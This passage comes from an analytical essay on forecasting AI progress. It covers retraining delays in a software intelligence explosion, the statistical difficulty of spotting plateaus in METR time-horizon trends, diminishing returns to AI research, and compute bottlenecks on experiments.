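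Even a real rise in how often new models appear would not prove that the generation time had fallen. A car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. Similarly, a company that starts a three-month training run every month will finish a model every month, but the lessons from each model will still take at least three months to reach a finished successor.

### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

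Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that retraining slows the acceleration of progress but doesn't prevent it. The note addresses the concern that progress could never accelerate much if every new generation needs a three-month training run.

The note starts from a rough estimate that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so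 acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

Forethought also ran a simple simulation, and its results give much less support for a quick explosion. The table shows the number of months from full automation until software efficiency goes to infinity in the model.

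| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process more than three times as long in the simulation that starts with a 100-day training run. Research in that simulation is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but training runs have not become shorter. The 20 per cent figure applies if companies have been shortening their runs all along. Retraining therefore slows a sudden jump to full automation much more than a gradual transition.

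By Ord's theorem, the infinities in this simulation can't occur if building and training the next system always takes at least some minimum time, so the figures are better read as rough durations for the accelerating phase. Shortening a training run from 90 days to one day on the same chips would take a 90-fold gain in efficiency, or about four years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate above, and progress used to shorten the run doesn't make the model more capable.

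The 20 per cent estimate rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that research and training are separate steps. Researchers can go on improving algorithms during a training run, so the real delay could be smaller. The second is that engineers can split a run over enough chips to shorten it. If they can't, Forethought accepts that the delay could be much larger.

### Improvements that need no retraining

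A company can also improve a model it has already trained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. For most techniques, getting the same benchmark improvement from extra training would have taken more than five times as much training compute, and for some, more than twenty times. Some techniques needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

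One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The extra training used about 0.1 per cent of the compute of its original training run. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates.

Partly for this reason, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that there may be ways around the months that training takes. The evidence partly supports this. A calculator helps a great deal with arithmetic but not with most other tasks, and Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much all the techniques could achieve in combination. Some of the techniques also make the model up to a hundred times more expensive to run.

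An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from doing this repeatedly to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because the harness is only a small part of what makes a good researcher. Short loops like this can add progress in the months between training runs, but they probably can't replace the runs for long.

### How much speed a floor still allows

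In early 2025 Forethought estimated that a new generation of frontier models arrived every one to two years, while a training run took about three months. If AI made all the other work instantaneous and training runs still took three months, new generations would arrive four to eight times as often. If each generation brought the same percentage improvement as before, the growth rate would also be four to eight times as high. It would be higher still if tireless AI researchers contributed more good ideas to each generation.

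A minimum generation time is a friction that slows growth without limiting what AI can eventually do. Growth could still be too fast for people to manage. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a capability that used to double every year would double ten times a year, growing about a thousandfold.

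## Why a coming slowdown is hard to read from a trend line

A logistic curve is only 10 per cent below an exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and only 50 per cent below at the inflection point. A forecaster can see a slowdown coming only if the measurement errors are smaller than these gaps.

Measurements of AI are rarely that good. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 117 to 480. Half of 214 is 107, just below the interval, so a single measurement could hardly distinguish unhindered growth from growth that had already reached its inflection point.

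A series of measurements helps more, but not as much as one might hope. On a logistic curve, 1/A equals 1/K plus a term that shrinks exponentially, so three equally spaced readings are enough to calculate the ceiling K. The table shows how the ceiling depends on the third yearly reading when the first two are 10 and 40.

| Third reading | Compared with 160 | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | same | none (pure exponential) |
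| 152 | 5% lower | 1,720 |
| 144 | 10% lower | 820 |
| 128 | 20% lower | 370 |
| 80 | 50% lower | 100 |

An error of 5 per cent in one reading can make endless growth look like growth that stops at 1,720. If the third reading comes out slightly above 160, the growth looks faster than exponential and no logistic curve fits. More readings help, but the early ones carry little information about the ceiling because it hardly affected growth then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data: small differences on the left side of the curve lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

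Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling is uncertain by less than 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. But data that cover half of the curve already reach the inflection point, so the rule is little help for getting an earlier warning. METR's errors are also far larger than the 10 per cent the rule allows.

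Theodore Modis writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that S-curve forecasts tend to be too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and noisy data make this worse. He tries to compensate by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

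### Epidemics before their peak

Epidemics are a good test of whether a slowdown can be forecast, because forecasters understand how they spread and get new data every day. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that no one can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still growing.

Researchers modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, including the effect of the lockdown. Their model matched the daily cases up to 29 March 2020 well, but the parameter values that fitted those cases gave forecasts whose 95 per cent range ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all, and the peak came around 18 April.

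Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, and Castro and colleagues think this may be an important reason the forecast was wrong. But they found the same problem in artificial data with no errors or missing cases. Slightly different parameter values fitted those data equally well but gave very different predictions for a few weeks later.

They also found that a bend in the curve does not guarantee a peak. As people go into lockdown, the epidemic moves to a lower exponential growth rate, and the curve bends even if that rate is still positive. Similarly, a visible slowdown in AI could mean a permanently longer doubling time rather than an approaching ceiling.

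Turning points are easier to find afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto, could detect three of them five to ten days after they occurred.

### A sigmoid for AI

METR's time horizons offer a similar test for AI. METR gives models about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Unlike the percentage scores discussed in Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a time horizon has no maximum. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

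Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

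At the time, METR put OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes, GPT-5 at 138 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173. The sigmoid's ceiling must have been low, because a logistic curve that passes near these values and has its midpoint in June 2025 levels off at a little under four hours. METR had already published a higher estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, of 289 minutes, with a very wide interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

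Much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from measuring errors in raw minutes. METR's early estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, so a curve that gives twice that adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20 per cent adds about 1,200. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line, and even large percentage errors on earlier models barely affect the total. For example, the logistic curve with a ceiling just under four hours would give GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute.

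METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. This suits the data better because the measurement errors are roughly multiplicative. METR's line therefore minimises a different kind of error from the one Ge and colleagues used to compare the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they judged each curve on the data they had fitted it to. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

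Their second model tries to explain why a plateau might come. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in late 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

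Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points levels off after the last inflection point. Their proof assumes that every component is present from the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall. METR's series has instead sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days for models since the beginning of 2024. A new component that arrives partway through can cause a speed-up, and the fitted model allows for this by including the reasoning component only for AI models that have reasoning.

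A later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the goal is not a rigorous forecast.

### What the next models showed

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its series on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. The corrected estimate of its time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, about three times the sigmoid's ceiling. The comparison is slightly unfair because METR had revised its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, but a ceiling raised by the same proportion would still be under six hours.

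On METR's measure, the old exponential trend, which doubled every seven months, was too low, as was the plateau. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, the old trend would have reached only about 230 minutes by February.

Reading an acceleration from Opus 4.6 alone would be just as rash. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that its horizon was twice as long as that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. A review of the method by METR (2026) shows that such figures depend heavily on a few tasks and on the choice of curve. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above the adjusted ceiling. The estimate falls mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research problems.

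In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the performance was strictly better. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50 per cent line at a shorter task length.

Time estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model exceeds a test's range, progress can appear to have stopped, or a few lucky successes can produce a very high estimate.

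The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

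Task length may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves at a steady pace could move quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down on longer tasks.

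METR released new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

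A separate METR investigation covered Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). These results cover one company and use a different measure, but they show no sign of the plateau that the two-part model projected for the second half of 2026.

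Ramez Naam disputes how much of this carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that the length of real research tasks that AI could handle with 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, progress on tests and in the laboratory may follow different curves, so one could plateau without the other.

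The forecast of an early plateau has therefore failed on METR's measure, but that does not refute the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues point out that anyone who extends the exponential is in effect assuming further breakthroughs. Growth has been faster since 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, which fits their explanation. If the gains from reasoning training level off and nothing comparable follows, growth could still slow sharply, but later and at a much higher level than the sigmoid implied.

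### Plateaus called too early

Scott Alexander replied to the paper in May 2026 in his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids. He accepts that every exponential must end but objects to assuming that it will end just when someone is analysing it. He gives two other examples. Official energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off, but it kept growing. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. This also made the UN slow to predict a peak in world population, because predicting a plateau too early in one quantity can delay the predicted plateau in another that depends on it.

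Alexander picked these examples because they were spectacular failures, so they do not show how often early forecasts of a plateau are right. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22 per cent chance that it will end within two years.

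The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend, now seven years old, ends within two years, more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance that a random moment falls in the last two ninths of a lifetime is 2/9, or 22 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years is one half.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017, the date he gives for GPT-1, as another possible start, which would lower the chance to 2/11, or 18 per cent. But the faster trend, with a doubling time of 89 days, covers only models since the beginning of 2024. It was about 2.4 years old when he wrote, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/4.4, or 45 per cent. That trend could end with a return to a seven-month doubling time, which would be a slowdown but not a plateau.

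The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is doubtful too. People are more likely to ask how long a trend will last when it is already attracting huge amounts of money and attention, which may be when it is nearest its limits. The rule also implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. That makes sense for a geyser or a long-running play, but exponential growth that needs ever more money and chips should get harder to sustain every year.

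The hyperbola that von Foerster and his co-authors published in 1960 fitted almost two thousand years of world population data. Lindy's law would have put the chance of that trend ending within three years at about 0.15 per cent, yet population growth peaked in 1963. A single case chosen in hindsight cannot refute a rule about probabilities, but it shows that a long record is a poor guide once the process behind it changes. Alexander says he does not know what the assumption behind his 22 per cent would mean for AI, and he offers Lindy's law only as a fallback for people who have no model of the process.

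### Knowing what drives the trend

Outside knowledge can help locate a turning point when the data alone cannot. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* describes the Zika epidemic in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of the epidemic's final size settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and they become scarce in May each year, so the turning point was likely to come before then. When the researchers assumed a date closer to the real turning point, their estimate of the final size came closer to the one from the full data.

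Anyone who knew on 29 March 2020 that businesses in Spain would close the next day had information that no curve fitted to past COVID-19 cases could contain.

AI forecasters know some of what drives the trend. As Alexander notes, they know how data centres work and what they cost, so they can estimate how long companies could keep building them at the current rate. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and they do not know why models improve so regularly with scale or whether that will continue. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, because more data points on METR's chart will not show this until the breakthrough has come or growth has slowed.

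## Diminishing returns to research

A forecast of when AI progress will slow needs a model of the research behind it, and economists have a standard one. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how productivity grows in a whole economy. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, his equation reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets how productive each unit of effort is. The exponent λ sets how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per year. Usually they make less than twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work, an effect Ord calls "stepping on toes".

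The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as A rises, an effect Ord calls fishing out. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). With a fixed staff and β = 1, this rate halves every time A doubles. With β = 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed staff could sustain exponential growth forever.

If β is above zero, steady exponential growth requires a growing research effort. Growth stays steady when efficiency, A, grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, R. This ratio is the return to research. If it is 2, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort, and if it is 0.5, efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of effort.

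### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year. MIT Sloan reports that the number of researchers working on yields of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton also rose, between 3-fold and 25-fold from 1960 to 2015, while yields kept growing slowly.

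The return to research can be high even when research productivity is falling. Research effort growing at 6.8 per cent a year takes a little over 40 years to increase 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so the return to research on chips was about 5 doublings of density per doubling of effort.

Solomonoff's example ignored diminishing returns. Including them, with a return of 5 and no duplication of work (λ = 1 and β = 0.2), means that each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the last, instead of half as long. This delays the singularity only from 4 years to 4.7.

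For the American economy as a whole, the return looks much lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives a return of 0.27. They also found a serious weakness in the data, which come from Bloom and colleagues. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of figures provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A statistical test could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. There are good reasons to think that research drives productivity, but these data provide little further evidence for it.

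### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the compute C that runs it multiplied by its efficiency A, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Putting R = CA into the Jones equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the return to research is above 1.

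Eth and Davidson illustrate this threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before and slows down if it takes more.

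The table shows two versions of the equation, both starting at A = 1 with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year.

| Year | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (r = 0.5) | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.61 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 3.96 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | infinite |
| 8 | 25 | none |
| 18 | 100 | none |

In the middle column, A follows the quadratic curve (1 + t/2)². A grows by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, reaching 10 per cent a year when A is 100. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last, so A goes to infinity in year 2.

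The return to research determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. A return of 2 could mean λ = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the right-hand column, or λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, where each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. Historical data often can't distinguish these cases, because we can learn only the ratio λ/β from two quantities that both grow exponentially.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in efficiency, where the number of copies of the same researcher keeps growing but the copies don't get any smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. But the equation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could make it too optimistic.

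Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If efficiency first doubles in a month and the return is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, according to Eth and Davidson. Efficiency would then have improved roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year.

Ord's point that such diminishing returns never stop growth holds even in extreme cases. With λ = 0.5 and β = 3, A eventually passes every level, though it takes 126 years to reach 10 and about 40,000 years to reach 100. A ceiling requires another term in the model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds one by subtracting a fixed amount from the return each time software doubles, so that the return reaches zero at the ceiling. If the return starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and growth slows from then on.

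### Estimates of the return for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research in five areas of software. The last column shows the estimates they would have got by simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

| Area | Period | Return to research | 90 per cent range | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
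| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The chess data are by far the best. They consist of 255 measurements of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Chess is the only area with an estimate below 1, and its range follows from a standard error of 0.15. But the number of tests is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers, so the result may not show what extra thinking alone would achieve.

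The simple ratio is almost three times too high for chess. It works only when inputs and efficiency both grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

For each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for efficiency growth over the whole period. They combined it with the number of authors publishing in the field and deliberately vague prior assumptions about λ and β. The results are sensitive to both choices. The number of authors is also an uncertain measure of research effort, since ideas spill over from other fields and faster computers help too.

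Only the range for SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, lies entirely above 1. This estimate also has the weakest data. Its efficiency figure comes from a statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this into a doubling time of two years by assuming that hardware followed Moore's law.

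Other models build on these estimates. *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 for software and treats β as uncertain by about a factor of ten.

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 but argue that it leaves out much of what software research achieves. It covers only reductions in the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, while researchers also find new capabilities and better ways to use a trained model. Eth and Davidson's best guess is a return of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

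Davidson and Houlden make a similar calculation. They start from 1.4 and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because experimental compute would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. They then lower it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, because they expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits.

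A return of 1.2 implies acceleration, but the adjustments behind it are much larger than its margin above 1. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be about 0.6. Without the reduction for the fixed scale of hardware, it would be about 2.1. There are reasonable arguments for each adjustment, but the sizes are partly guesses. The estimates make a return above 1 plausible, but they don't show that it is likely.

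### How fast algorithms are improving

The return to research on language models depends on how fast their algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list four estimates, which differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, while Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For the entire process of building a model, including the work after pretraining, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 3.5 a year and Ho (2026) estimates 10.

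Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled every year, because both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. The last column of the table applies their assumption to all the estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | Pretraining, small models | 20 months | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times a year | Pretraining, largest models | 9 months | 0.8 |
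| 3 times a year | Pretraining | 7.6 months | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times a year | Entire process | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| 10 times a year | Entire process | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly in scope. An estimate for pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning and other later improvements, so it should be lower than one for the entire process. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the estimates will also vary with the size of the models studied.

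Neither explains why one estimate for the entire process is 3.5 and another is 10. Poor data may be part of the reason. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they attribute to it any improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. Suppose a new model would have needed 100 units of compute with last year's algorithms. If it used 10, algorithms have improved tenfold, but if it used 30, only 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that figures for training compute since 2024 are uncertain.

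Even the threefold estimate has a wide margin of error. Eth and Davidson give Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time as 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold increase per year.

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate and get a return of about 1, right at the threshold. They don't claim much precision. They don't know how companies divide research spending between staff and compute, and they use the same simple ratio that gave an estimate nearly three times too high for chess. Research effort may also have started to grow much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold and algorithms are not improving any faster, the return is below 1.

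### Growth spurts

So far A has been a single number, but an AI system has many parts. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect happen when AI speeds up some of these parts and the rest hold the system back.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and that both are necessary. The compute each one needs is the inverse of its efficiency, and the total is the sum of the two:

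1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

At first both efficiencies are 2, so each process takes half a unit of compute and A is 1. AI then improves only the second process.

| A₂ | Compute for second process | Total compute | A | Gain in A from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 1.88 | 6% |
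| infinite | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | – |

The first doubling of A₂ makes the whole system a third more efficient, but the fourth adds only 6 per cent. Even if the second process needed no compute, A could not pass 2, because the first would still take half a unit. The possible gain depends on how compute is split at the start. If the process that AI can improve starts with 90 per cent of it, overall efficiency can rise up to tenfold.

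Progress may not stall completely. If people keep improving the first process threefold a year, overall efficiency also ends up growing about threefold a year. The spurt then permanently raises the level of efficiency, but only temporarily raises its growth rate.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has a low ceiling. For example, the chip routines mentioned earlier, called kernels, can improve only about twofold. At the threefold yearly rate, a twofold gain equals less than eight months of ordinary progress. If AI found the whole improvement in a single month, efficiency would grow that month at an annual rate of about 4,000-fold. Someone who extrapolated from that month would predict an explosion, even though no further gains from kernels remained.

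Such gains can run out quickly. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on people kept bringing gains. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they can't show how soon agents would stall on other tasks.

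Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures, where results are hard to check. As the easily checked parts become more efficient, the other parts account for more of the remaining cost. Another period of fast progress would then require AI to become good at improving those other parts.

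## Experiments and the compute they use

In the last set of equations, once AI took over all the research, it needed chips only to run on. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, because theory is too weak to predict whether an idea will work. A researcher may have good reasons to think that a different mix of training data will help, but to find out, they have to train one model on the new mix and another on the old one, then compare them. If AI supplies a thousand times as many researchers and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas.

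The extra researchers could still think harder about which experiments to run, or learn more from smaller ones. How much they would achieve depends on how far thought can substitute for experiments, and there is very little good evidence on that.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released.

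The total is partly an estimate. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and said the research figure was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Their share of the actual computation is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

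The split shows that companies value experiments highly, but not how well they could manage with fewer of them.

### How far labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard function from economics to describe this. Research effort R depends on experimental compute E and labour L, which includes both people and AI:

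R = (γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures how much compute matters at the start, when E, L and R all equal 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where its limit is R = E^γ L^(1−γ).

Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks to zero. What remains is:

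maximum R = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, this is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how much research effort rises on the way to that limit.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

The results differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times the labour. We therefore can't learn much from modest amounts of AI help about what vast amounts would do.

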